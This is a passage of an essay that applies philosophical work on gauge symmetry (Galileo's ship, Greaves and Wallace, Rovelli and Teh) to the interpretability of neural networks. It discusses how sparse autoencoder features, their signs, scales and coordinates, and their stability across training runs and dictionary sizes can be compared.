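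Martens and Read also doubt Dewar's hope that sophistication always preserves explanations. They consider a modified version of Newton's theory in which only the ratios of masses affect how bodies move, so that doubling every mass is a symmetry. A sophisticated version could discard masses and keep only the ratios, but then nothing would explain why the ratios multiply as they do. It could instead keep the masses and deny only that there is a fact about which mass in one possible world is the same as a given mass in another. The second version keeps the explanation, but the symmetry alone is not a reason to choose it over the first.

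The same choice exists for features, and it is fairly clear that we should keep more than the ratios of a feature's coefficients. With only the ratios, we would lose the size of the contribution and the explanation of why the ratios multiply.

### Which version to use

The lines of strengths are hard to distinguish from the reduced theory. Each strength corresponds to exactly one contribution, so a theory of one is easily turned into a theory of the other. This fits the main argument of *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, that reduction and internal sophistication don't differ in any important way in theories of fields. Both build new mathematical objects that lack the unwanted distinctions, and which one to use depends on what we want to do with it. Even the reduced theory of gloves may leave out something we want. If we think a universe with a single glove could still contain a *left* glove,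 we need the original theory to express that.

In electromagnetism, there is a reason to hesitate before reducing, since the flux on the ring around the coil appeared only in transformations that leave the potential unchanged. This reason doesn't apply to features if no two of them make the same contribution on every input. Only one transformation then connects two related descriptions, because the contributions determine which features to pair, and each pair determines its d. There are no other transformations that could contain further information.

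The choice is therefore mostly a matter of convenience and depends on whether we are working with one dictionary or several. Gomes (2026), in *Making Symmetry Explicit*, surveyed standard physics textbooks to see when they deal with symmetry explicitly. Most of the time physicists can ignore it, just as they can turn a globe without changing the Earth's geography. In general relativity, it comes up mainly when they add structure that the symmetry doesn't preserve, such as a fixed flat background for weak gravitational waves. It also comes up when they have to compare models or join descriptions of neighbouring regions, even if they could ignore it within a single model.

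A researcher with one dictionary can likewise leave its order, signs and scales as the training run produced them. With two dictionaries, she has to deal with all three, and contributions make this easier. Suppose one feature has direction a and coefficient s, and a feature in the other dictionary has direction b and coefficient r on the same inputs. We can measure the similarity of their contributions by

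cos(a, b) × avg(sr)/√(avg(s²) avg(r²))

where cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between the directions and "avg" means the average over inputs. Reversing one feature changes the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same. For a feature and its mirror description, with directions (1,1) and (−1,−1), both factors are −1 and the similarity is 1. If two features share a direction but are never active together, or are always active together but have perpendicular directions, it is 0. Signs and scales no longer need any attention, and the only thing left to find is the pairing.

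## Features as parts of a working network

The similarity of two contributions depends on the cosine between their directions. That cosine can change even if the order, sign and scale of every feature stay fixed, because we can rewrite the network so that the layer produces different activation vectors but the network's outputs stay the same.

### Two groups of transformations

The next layer usually starts by multiplying the activation vector x by a matrix of weights W. We will call each row of W a reader, because it turns x into a single number by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results. Now take any invertible matrix L. Change the network so that the layer produces Lx instead of x, and replace the next layer's weights W by WL⁻¹. Then

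(WL⁻¹)(Lx) = Wx

so everything after this step stays the same.

In the example with two features, the dictionary's directions are (2,0) and (1,1), the coefficients are 3 and −1, and the activation vector x is (5,−1). A reader with weights (1,2) computes 5 − 2 = 3. If L subtracts the second entry of every vector from the first, the activation vector becomes (6,−1), and the compensating reader, with weights (1,3), still computes 6 − 3 = 3. The direction (2,0) does not change, but (1,1) becomes (0,1). The angle between the two directions therefore increases from 45 to 90 degrees, while the coefficients remain 3 and −1.

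| | Relabelling features (the residual group) | Changing the layer's coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Stay the same | Change |
| The activation vector | Stays the same | Changes |
| A feature's coefficients | Can change | Stay the same |
| The cosine between two features' directions | Can only change sign | Can take any value between −1 and 1 |
| What a feature adds to a reader's sum | Stays the same | Stays the same |

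We multiply a feature's contribution by a reader's weights to find what the feature adds to that reader's sum. The first feature adds 6 and the second adds −3 in both versions of the network. So a change of coordinates alters a feature's contribution but not what the next layer gets from it.

Calling the second kind of change a redundancy requires a further assumption, that we care only about the network's function, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Relabelling changes only the researcher's notes, but changing coordinates produces a network with different weights. Anyone who opens the file can see which version it is, so the difference is detectable by Dasgupta's test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related point when it describes the claim that features are directions as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations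 they treat as the same.

### What a ReLU leaves of the freedom

L could be any invertible matrix because the next step was linear. Suppose instead that we want to transform the numbers z that go *into* a layer of ReLU neurons, and undo the change afterwards. This works only if some matrix B satisfies

ReLU(Lz) = B ReLU(z) for every z

Let eᵢ be the input that is 1 at neuron i and 0 elsewhere. If z is −eᵢ, the right-hand side is zero, so column i of L can't contain a negative number. If z is eᵢ, column i of L must equal column i of B, so B = L. Suppose some row of L has two positive entries, p at neuron i and q at neuron j. If z is eᵢ − eⱼ, that row gives ReLU(p − q) on the left and p on the right, which can't be equal. Since L is invertible, each row and each column therefore has exactly one non-zero entry. So L can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

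Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out the corresponding group for other functions in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. An S-shaped sigmoid allows only reorderings. A bell-shaped function also allows sign flips, and squaring allows reorderings and any non-zero rescaling, the residual group of Comon's theorem. The function between layers thus limits the freedom in the weights, much as assumptions about coefficients limit the freedom in a dictionary.

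An ordinary sparse autoencoder has the same symmetry group as a ReLU layer because it is a network with a ReLU layer whose neurons are the features. Relabelling the features changes the autoencoder's weights but not the language model's.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the result on a small image network. They transformed the numbers going into one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering with positive rescalings than after a random rotation, which later weights can almost never undo exactly.

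A ReLU layer therefore has special axes, one for each neuron. This may explain why single neurons are often easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In the image networks Godfrey and colleagues examined, rotating the axes made units harder to interpret where a ReLU followed, but not elsewhere. Language models also have a residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that no operation there singles out the neuron axes, so features may lie along arbitrary directions.

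### Gauge redundancy in the weights

In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Terin (2026) treats the positive rescalings as a gauge redundancy of the weights. Suppose the weights going into a hidden neuron form a vector of length 8 and those going out form one of length 2. Halving the first and doubling the second gives both length 4. The product of the lengths stays at 16, but their ratio changes from 4 to 1. Terin applied 200 such random rescalings to a trained network with 20 hidden neurons, and the outputs changed on average by about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

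Terin also fixed the gauge by adding a penalty to the training loss that is smallest when the two lengths are equal. At one high learning rate, ordinary training became unstable while training with the penalty remained stable, though its error was larger than that of ordinary training at lower rates. A weak penalty hardly affected the error and a strong one increased it. He therefore warns that the strength of the penalty isn't like a gauge parameter in physics, which has no effect on predictions.

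Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have more freedom in their attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head multiplies by one matrix, W_V, and then by another, W_O, with nothing non-linear in between. Any invertible matrix S can therefore go into the first if its inverse goes into the second:

(W_O S⁻¹)(S W_V) = W_O W_V

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) concludes that only the product is identifiable. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar freedom in the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly one token attends to another, and adds that we can reorder the heads. Many models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which limits the freedom in the query and key matrices. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026),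 we can still multiply a head's query weights by a positive number and divide its key weights by the same number.

Such changes don't affect what the network does now, but they affect what it learns next. A toy network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, has the same function with weights 1 and 1 as with weights 2 and 1/2. If we take one gradient step of size 0.1 to increase the output for the input 1, the two versions no longer have the same function. The gradient for each weight is the other weight, so the first pair becomes 1.1 and 1.1, with product 1.21, and the second becomes 2.05 and 0.7, with product 1.435. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports that no standard optimiser avoids this problem for transformers. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that rankings of attention heads by gradient size can change too, so a researcher who uses them to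 decide which heads matter may be measuring the choice among equivalent weights.

### Cosines in two versions of a network

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) examines how much a change of coordinates can affect the geometry of a layer. Cain trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In each, he multiplied the activation vectors of a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the weights of the final classifier by the matrix's inverse. Only a linear step followed the layer, so the two changes cancelled apart from rounding, and the networks made the same prediction for every image as before.

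He then compared the cosines between the activation vectors of different images. They changed by 0.133 on average for the digits and by 0.050 for the photographs. He also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The overlap, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.721 for the digits and 0.723 for the photographs. This means that an image kept roughly eight of its ten neighbours, since two lists of ten that share eight images contain twelve different images and have an overlap of 0.67. Cain overstates the effect when he writes that roughly 28% of neighbours changed. The overlap fell by about 28% from 1, the score for an unchanged list.

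The size of the effect depends on the matrix. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, but when Cain used a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the cosines for the photographs changed by about 0.08 on average and 37% of images got a different nearest neighbour. Since he chose the matrices himself, these figures show that the geometry can change a lot without affecting predictions, but not how much it differs between ordinarily trained networks. The figures are for cosines between activation vectors, but feature directions transform in the same way, so the cosines between them can change too.

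Standard methods for comparing networks don't solve the problem either. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled the neurons of large image networks without changing their functions and compared the activations before and after. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value gave a score indicating exact equivalence. Armenta's alternative is a matrix that, for ReLU networks, depends only on the network's function near a given input. Each row corresponds to one possible answer and shows how much each part of the input contributes to it.

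The matrix is the same for any two networks that compute the same function near the input, even if they have different numbers of layers, so it can't be used to study the features of a particular layer. Someone who accepts only properties of the function as real can't count hidden features as real. Quantities that differ between such networks are also useful in practice. In a test of methods for detecting images altered to fool a network, ordinary hidden activations did better than the matrix with five of six detectors.

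### Choosing an inner product

Measuring an angle requires an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The usual rule multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Cain's change of coordinates has the same effect on cosines as keeping the old vectors and changing the rule, so we need to ask whether anything makes one rule the right one.

Cain suggests whitening, which transforms the activation vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. For the digits, the variance along the layer's main axes ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening, and afterwards it was 1 along all of them. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, the whitened inner product of u and v is u·Σ⁻¹v. A change of coordinates L turns Σ into LΣLᵀ, and

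(Lu)·(LΣLᵀ)⁻¹(Lv) = u·Σ⁻¹v

so whitened angles don't depend on the coordinates. They do depend on the inputs, since different texts or images have a different covariance.

Whitened angles may also be less informative about directions than we would hope. For a square dictionary, they depend only on how the coefficients vary together. In the two-feature example, suppose the coefficients are independent and have variance one. Then Σ has the rows (5,1) and (1,1), and the whitened inner product of (2,0) and (1,1) is zero. Whitening makes all the directions in a square dictionary perpendicular whenever the coefficients are uncorrelated. If the two coefficients had a correlation of 0.6, the whitened cosine would be −0.6, whatever the original angle between the directions was.

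The same question arises at a language model's last step, where the model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a pair of transformations, one for the context vectors and one for the word vectors, that change the vectors but not the model's probabilities. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose choosing the inner product based on meaning, so that concepts that can vary separately, such as a word's language and its gender, have perpendicular directions. This "causal inner product" also connects a concept's direction among the context vectors to its direction among the word vectors.

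They put this into practice with a whitening transformation, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) agrees that this weakens the evidence, since even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Finding that two unrelated concepts are perpendicular therefore doesn't show that the inner product is the right one.

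The network's design can be a better guide. Cain mentions that normalisation steps may restrict the choice of coordinates, and we can work out how for a common kind. Many language models divide the activation vector by a multiple of its length before passing it to a layer. A change of coordinates then leaves the outputs unchanged only if it scales the length of every activation vector by the same factor. If the vectors can point in any direction, the change must be a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with an overall change of size, and all of these preserve angles.

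In such a model, the angle between two features also affects what the network computes. If two features contribute vectors of lengths 3 and 4, and nothing else contributes, the activation vector has length 5 when they are at right angles and length 7 when they are parallel. The normalisation divides by a larger number in the second case, so each feature has less effect on the next layer. This is a good reason to treat ordinary angles in these layers as facts about the network. It applies only if we keep the normalisation step as it is, because if we rewrote that step to use a different inner product, we could again choose any coordinates.

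### Galileo's ship

All these transformations change a layer and its readers together. In Galileo's best-known example of a symmetry, only one part of the world changes. He imagined people in a closed cabin below the deck of a ship, watching how things move. If the ship travels smoothly, they can't tell from anything in the cabin whether it is moving, but they can find out by looking at the shore. If the shore and the rest of the universe were moving with the ship, looking out would not help.

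Greaves and Wallace (2011), in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, use the example to explain how symmetries can have observable consequences even if, as most philosophers of physics believe, a symmetry of the whole universe only redescribes it. They divide the world into a subsystem, such as the cabin, and its environment, and transform only the subsystem. Sometimes this still only redescribes the whole, as when we change the electromagnetic potential in a region by the gradient of a function that vanishes near the region's edge. Such symmetries of the subsystem, which Greaves and Wallace call "interior", have no observable consequences.

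A boost of the ship leaves the inside of the cabin and the shore unchanged but changes the relation between them, so it isn't interior. Similarly, if we split a beam of electrons in two and shift the phase of one half by 180 degrees, no measurement on that half alone will reveal the shift, but the interference pattern is different when we bring the halves back together.

In other cases, the transformed subsystem no longer fits its surroundings, so we have to change those too. For example, we can raise the potential inside Faraday's hollow vessel only by putting charge on the outside.

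Philosophers disagree about whether this applies to local symmetries, which can vary from point to point. Friederich, in *Symmetry, empirical equivalence, and identity*, starts from Greaves and Wallace's framework, adds some assumptions, and derives the opposite result for local symmetries. The dispute matters little for features, because we rescale or reverse a feature in the same way on every input. The relevant comparison is the boost of a ship, which *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries* (2021) presents as the standard case of a symmetry with direct, though strictly relational, empirical significance.

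### A feature and its readers

In the ship analogy, the layer is the ship and the later layers are the shore. The reader with weights (1,2) computed 3 from the original activation vector (5,−1). If we relabel the second feature by giving it the direction (−1,−1) and the coefficient 1, the activation vector does not change, so the reader still computes 3. If we change the coordinates of the layer and the reader together, which is like boosting both the ship and the shore, the activation vector changes but the reader still computes 3.

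Now suppose we reverse the second feature's contribution, from (−1,−1) to (1,1), without changing the reader. The activation vector becomes (6,0) + (1,1) = (7,1), and the reader computes 7 + 2 = 9. This alters what the network does, whatever labels or coordinates we choose.

The comparison with the ship is exact only if the reversal is also undetectable from inside the layer. If the feature's coefficient has a symmetric distribution and is independent of the others, reversing its contribution on every input leaves the overall distribution of activation vectors unchanged. A researcher who had only that distribution couldn't detect the reversal, even though the network's outputs would be different. If the coefficient's distribution is skewed, the reversal moves the long tail to the other side, so she could detect it without looking at the later layers.

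The second feature lowers this reader's sum by 3 on this input, whichever way we choose to point its direction, although the sign of its coefficient, negative here, depends on that choice. If we reverse the direction, the coefficient changes sign, but so does the product of the reader's weights and the direction, so the effect on the sum stays the same. A change of coordinates affects neither the coefficient nor that product. The effect on the sum is a fact about the feature's orientation relative to a reader, which the argument from symmetry left out because it was based on the assumption that activations were the only evidence.

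The sign of the neuron that reads a feature may also be a convention. In a network like Yoshino's, we can reverse all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron without changing the output, and the feature then raises the neuron's sum where it used to lower it. But we can trace the neuron's effect through later neurons to the output. The numbers there have a meaning outside the network, such as the score of the word "burglary", and we can't reverse them without changing the model's predictions. So the network determines whether a feature raises or lowers that score on a given input, even if all the signs in between are conventions.

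Some features may have no such orientation. The reader with weights (1,2) gives zero for the direction (2,−1), since 2 − 2 = 0, so reversing a contribution along that direction doesn't change the reader's sum. If every reader of a layer gave zero for a feature, reversing the feature's contribution would not change the output. For the rest of the network, the reversal would be an interior symmetry in Greaves and Wallace's sense, although someone who recorded the layer's activations could still detect it.

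### Gauge variables as handles

The physicist Carlo Rovelli draws a general conclusion about gauge from cases where two systems meet. In his 2013 paper *Why gauge?*, he returns to his toy theory of objects on a line, whose laws involve only relative velocities, and imagines the objects as spaceships. A fleet of three ships has two invariant distances between neighbours, and a fleet of two has one. When the fleets meet, there are five ships in a row and four distances. The fourth is the distance from the last ship of one fleet to the first ship of the other:

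c = y₁ − x₃

where y₁ and x₃ are positions, which each fleet's own theory treats as redundant. If we had kept only the invariants of each fleet, we would have had to add a new variable to describe the meeting.

Rovelli concludes that gauge variables are "handles" through which systems couple. In electromagnetism, for example, the standard equations couple charged matter to the potential, even though we can predict only gauge-invariant quantities when the field is on its own. *Gauge Is More Than Mathematical Redundancy* (Rovelli 2020) makes the same point about dividing a region of space in two. The loops inside each part carry less information than the loops of the whole region, as we saw with the ring around the coil. Rovelli also thinks that we can measure a gauge variable even when we can't predict it. The second fleet can measure how far away x₃ is, but the first fleet's laws don't determine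 the answer.

Features depend on this kind of relation even more than the fleets do. Suppose a layer has as many independent feature directions as dimensions. We can always find coordinates in which the directions are (1,0), (0,1) and so on, so under changes of coordinates the directions on their own have no invariants at all. The same is true of an equal number of independent readers. Together, however, each reader and each direction have a product that no change of coordinates affects. With readers (1,2) and (0,1) and directions (2,0) and (1,1), the products are

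| | Direction (2,0) | Direction (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader (1,2) | 2 | 3 |
| Reader (0,1) | 0 | 1 |

For an activation vector with 768 entries, there would be 589,824 of them. Relabelling the features can still reorder, reverse or rescale the columns, but multiplying each column by its feature's coefficient removes the effect of signs and scales.

Teh (2013), in *Some remarks on Rovelli's 'Why Gauge?'*, accepts that gauge-dependent quantities contain information about how a system could couple to others, but doubts that real gauge theories work like the fleets. Both fleets consist of ships, whereas electromagnetism couples two different kinds of thing, a gauge field and matter. More importantly, we can describe each fleet without the other. Physicists normally can't define a matter field with a local symmetry until they have the gauge field, so they can't count the invariants of each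 separately and find that one is missing. The story also treats one fleet as a reference point for measuring the other, whereas in a gauge theory we would naturally compare one matter field with another and use the gauge field to relate them.

Teh adds that a strong version of Rovelli's claim would need a general argument that systems can couple *only* through gauge-dependent quantities, and he leaves that argument to future work. Guay (2017), in *Why gauge? Rovelli and Teh on electrodynamics*, grants part of the criticism but suggests that an example from condensed matter physics supports Rovelli better.

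Teh's most serious objection doesn't carry over to neural networks. We can list a layer's directions without mentioning its readers, and the readers' weights without mentioning the directions, so the two are as separable as the fleets. They differ in kind, like a gauge field and matter, but we can still count what each leaves out. The coupling between them doesn't require absolute signs either. A feature can raise or lower a reader's sum even if its direction has no sign of its own, just as the fleets can be a definite distance apart even if no ship has an absolute position.

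Measurement also works much as it does in Rovelli's story. To detect a property such as French text, a researcher can train a probe, which is a reader outside the network. A probe with weights (1,0) gives 5 for the activation vector (5,−1). If someone then changes the layer's coordinates and adjusts only the network's own weights, the same probe gives 6, while the network's reader still computes 3. To get 5 again, the researcher has to change the probe's weights to (1,1).

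## Dictionaries that differ by more than order, sign and scale

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same network receive the same activation vectors, so changes of coordinates are not a concern. If their dictionaries differ only in the order, sign and scale of their features, researchers can translate one into the other. The comparison with gauge symmetry covers only that case, but separately trained dictionaries also differ in ways that no transformation in the residual group can undo.

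### Different starting values

An autoencoder's loss has many local minima, so the random values at the start of training can affect the dictionary it learns. Paulo and Belrose measured this effect by training two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. They counted features as shared only if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both encoder vectors and directions. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features by this test. In the larger model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

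Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10. So a single training run can miss features that people would want to know about.

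Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training helped, but about 8% of features still almost never recurred after ten billion tokens.

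Deleting unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. When they repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. The recurring features therefore seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned, and not just how autoencoders work.

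Agreement between runs falls when more features are active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k, the number of features that TopK keeps. The share of features with a match in both other runs was 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and 3% for k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% had matches in both.

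Their matches weren't coincidences. After a random rotation of one dictionary, which preserves all the angles within it, no feature in the other had a match at 0.7. The coefficients of matched features also had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for second-best matches.

In all three studies, every run saw the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match, so independent runs might agree less. Shared starting values are a bigger problem. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one design, the archetypal autoencoder, to its runs starting from the same values.

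### Different sizes

Nobody knows in advance how many features a layer has, so researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented much the same thing, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

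Features whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 of these when compared with the one with 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of about 0.3. Both dictionaries reconstructed text with this phrase less accurately than other text, but the increase in squared error was twice as large for the smaller one.

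Small and large dictionaries sometimes divide the same thing into different features, so a small dictionary is not always a large one with some features left out. Leask and colleagues give the example of images that show a red, green or blue circle, triangle or square. A small dictionary can use six features, three for colours and three for shapes, with two active on every image. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. Since training favours descriptions with few active features, an autoencoder can learn the second dictionary even though it contains no feature for blue.

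One way to look for features that are combinations of other features is to train a second autoencoder on a dictionary's directions, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features, the second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them per direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

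The parts also resembled features from smaller dictionaries trained directly on the activations. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but it suggests that many features in large dictionaries are combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

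### A consistency score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs, and that it can be high. They call two dictionaries strongly consistent if a reordering and a non-zero rescaling of each direction turn one into the other, which is the residual group again. To measure how close two dictionaries with n features come to this, they use

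(1/n) max Σ |aᵢ·bⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖‖bⱼ‖)

where the sum runs over matched pairs and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. Dividing by the lengths removes the scale, the absolute value removes the sign, and the maximum removes the order. The score is 1 only if the directions agree exactly up to the residual group.

The dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M had 16,384 features, and those trained on Gemma 2 2B had 65,536. In the table, "standard" means ReLU with a penalty on activity, and JumpReLU is a variant that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

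| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several levels of sparsity for each design and kept the most consistent. Chance alone would give a score of only about 0.15 on Pythia-160M, the expected cosine between a random direction in 768 dimensions and the closest of 16,384 others.

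A score of 0.82 is compatible with the finding that two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features, because the score is an average over pairs. If half of all pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.64, the score would be 0.82, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair had a cosine of 0.82, the score would be the same and all would pass. Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M were closer to the first case. About 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and the rest ranged down to 0.07.

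The pairs with low cosines were different features, not the same features in different notation. Song and colleagues generated a written explanation of each feature and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while those with the lowest cosines scored 1.7.

The low scores for the standard design are surprising, because Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. With just over 60 active features, 81% of features in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, although the ReLU dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. Song and colleagues' standard dictionaries contained many features that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average because rare features agree less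 between runs. The studies also differ in models, layers and training settings, and it isn't clear which design is the most consistent.

For most of these designs, the absolute value in the score can overstate agreement. Where coefficients can't be negative, a direction's sign is invariant, so two features with a cosine of −0.9 push the activation vector in nearly opposite directions, yet the score counts them as agreeing at 0.9. Rescaling doesn't change the score directly, since cosines ignore length. *Aligned Training* names the freedom to rescale as one source of instability between runs, but that freedom can lower the score only by changing the course of training.

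### Stable directions, unstable coefficients

Even a perfect score would leave open whether two autoencoders give the same coefficients. Nelson and colleagues therefore include both in their definition of identifiability. Let two autoencoders, trained separately on unlimited data, have dictionaries A and A′ with directions of length one, and coefficients s(x) and s′(x). The design is nearly identifiable if there is a signed permutation Π, the same for every input, such that

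‖A − A′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖s(x) − Πs′(x)‖ ≤ ε₂

for almost every input x. The numbers ε₁ and ε₂ are tolerances. If both are zero, the autoencoders differ only in order and sign.

Nelson and colleagues prove that the first condition doesn't guarantee the second. They construct a dictionary for which any sparse encoder has a rival that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features. A small version has the directions (1,0), (0,1), (0.8,0.6) and (0.6,0.8), with two features active at a time. Then

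(1.4, 1.4) = 1.4·(1,0) + 1.4·(0,1) = 1·(0.8,0.6) + 1·(0.6,0.8)

Two autoencoders could share exactly this dictionary and still have no active feature in common on this input. The result shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained dictionaries have this property.

To exclude such cases, they require that combinations of features keep roughly the length that they would have if the directions were at right angles. Take the features active on either of two inputs, and let v be any list of coefficients for them. For some δ below 1, we need

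(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

The small dictionary fails this condition if one input activates the first two features and another activates the last two. The vector v = (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1) then gives Av = 0, although ‖v‖² = 5.92. The classical version of the condition covers every possible combination of features, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, so they can estimate how well a trained dictionary satisfies it.

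Given this condition, both the directions and the coefficients are nearly fixed up to a signed permutation, and the tolerances shrink to zero with the reconstruction error. The theorem also assumes that the error is small on every input, that no two features always occur together, and that the coefficients vary enough. (While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of the last assumption was too weak and strengthened it.)

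The idea of the proof is easiest to see when each input has two active features. French legal texts produce activation vectors in one plane, and French medical texts produce vectors in another. The two planes meet only along the line of the French feature. A second autoencoder that reconstructs the same vectors accurately must have nearly the same planes, so its planes must meet along nearly the same line.

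Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE (iSAE) starts from AbsTopK, which allows negative coefficients, and adds a penalty for violating the length condition. A second version, iSAE-ME, also computes the coefficients in several steps instead of one. Nelson and colleagues first tested both on simulated data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.61 for TopK, 0.93 for iSAE and 0.999 for iSAE-ME. TopK was at a disadvantage because the simulated coefficients could be negative.

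AbsTopK's directions agreed at 0.94 between two runs, but the overlap between the runs' active features (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) was only 0.49. When a slower algorithm computed the coefficients from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91. So the encoder, not the dictionary, caused most of the instability here.

The gains were smaller on real activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. All the autoencoders had 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time.

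| Model | Autoencoder | Average cosine | Overlap of active features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
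| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active features on a typical input of Pythia-160M. iSAE runs shared about 28 and plain AbsTopK runs about 31, so iSAE's added penalty didn't help there. On DINOv2, iSAE had the highest overlap. The version with the more powerful encoder reconstructed both models' activations most accurately but had the lowest average cosine and overlap, so better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make runs more similar.

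### Agreement and truth

Nelson and colleagues distinguish agreement between runs from recovery of the true sources of the data. We can measure agreement on any network, but we can measure recovery only when we know the sources, as in a simulation. They call agreement a prerequisite for recovery, because two dictionaries that differ can't both be right.

Agreement between runs is not sufficient, though. Every run might merge two features that always occur together, and the runs would then agree but all be wrong about the number of sources. Likewise, every run on the coloured shapes could learn the same nine combinations.

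Recovery scores can also be higher than agreement scores. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, a dictionary with 160 features had to represent 80 true ones. The true features matched their best counterparts at 0.95 on average, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. The recovery score can be higher because it ignores the 80 features left over. Nelson and colleagues' prerequisite holds for whole dictionaries, but two dictionaries can each contain good versions of all the true features and still differ in the rest.

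Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network trained to classify its inputs would recover the true sources in the first place. Their main theorem about individual neurons assumes as many neurons as sources. The sources must be non-negative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed, and all classes must be equally common and equally variable in a certain sense. The neurons' activations must be non-negative too. Among all networks that classify as well as possible, the one with the smallest average squared activation then satisfies

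h = DPz

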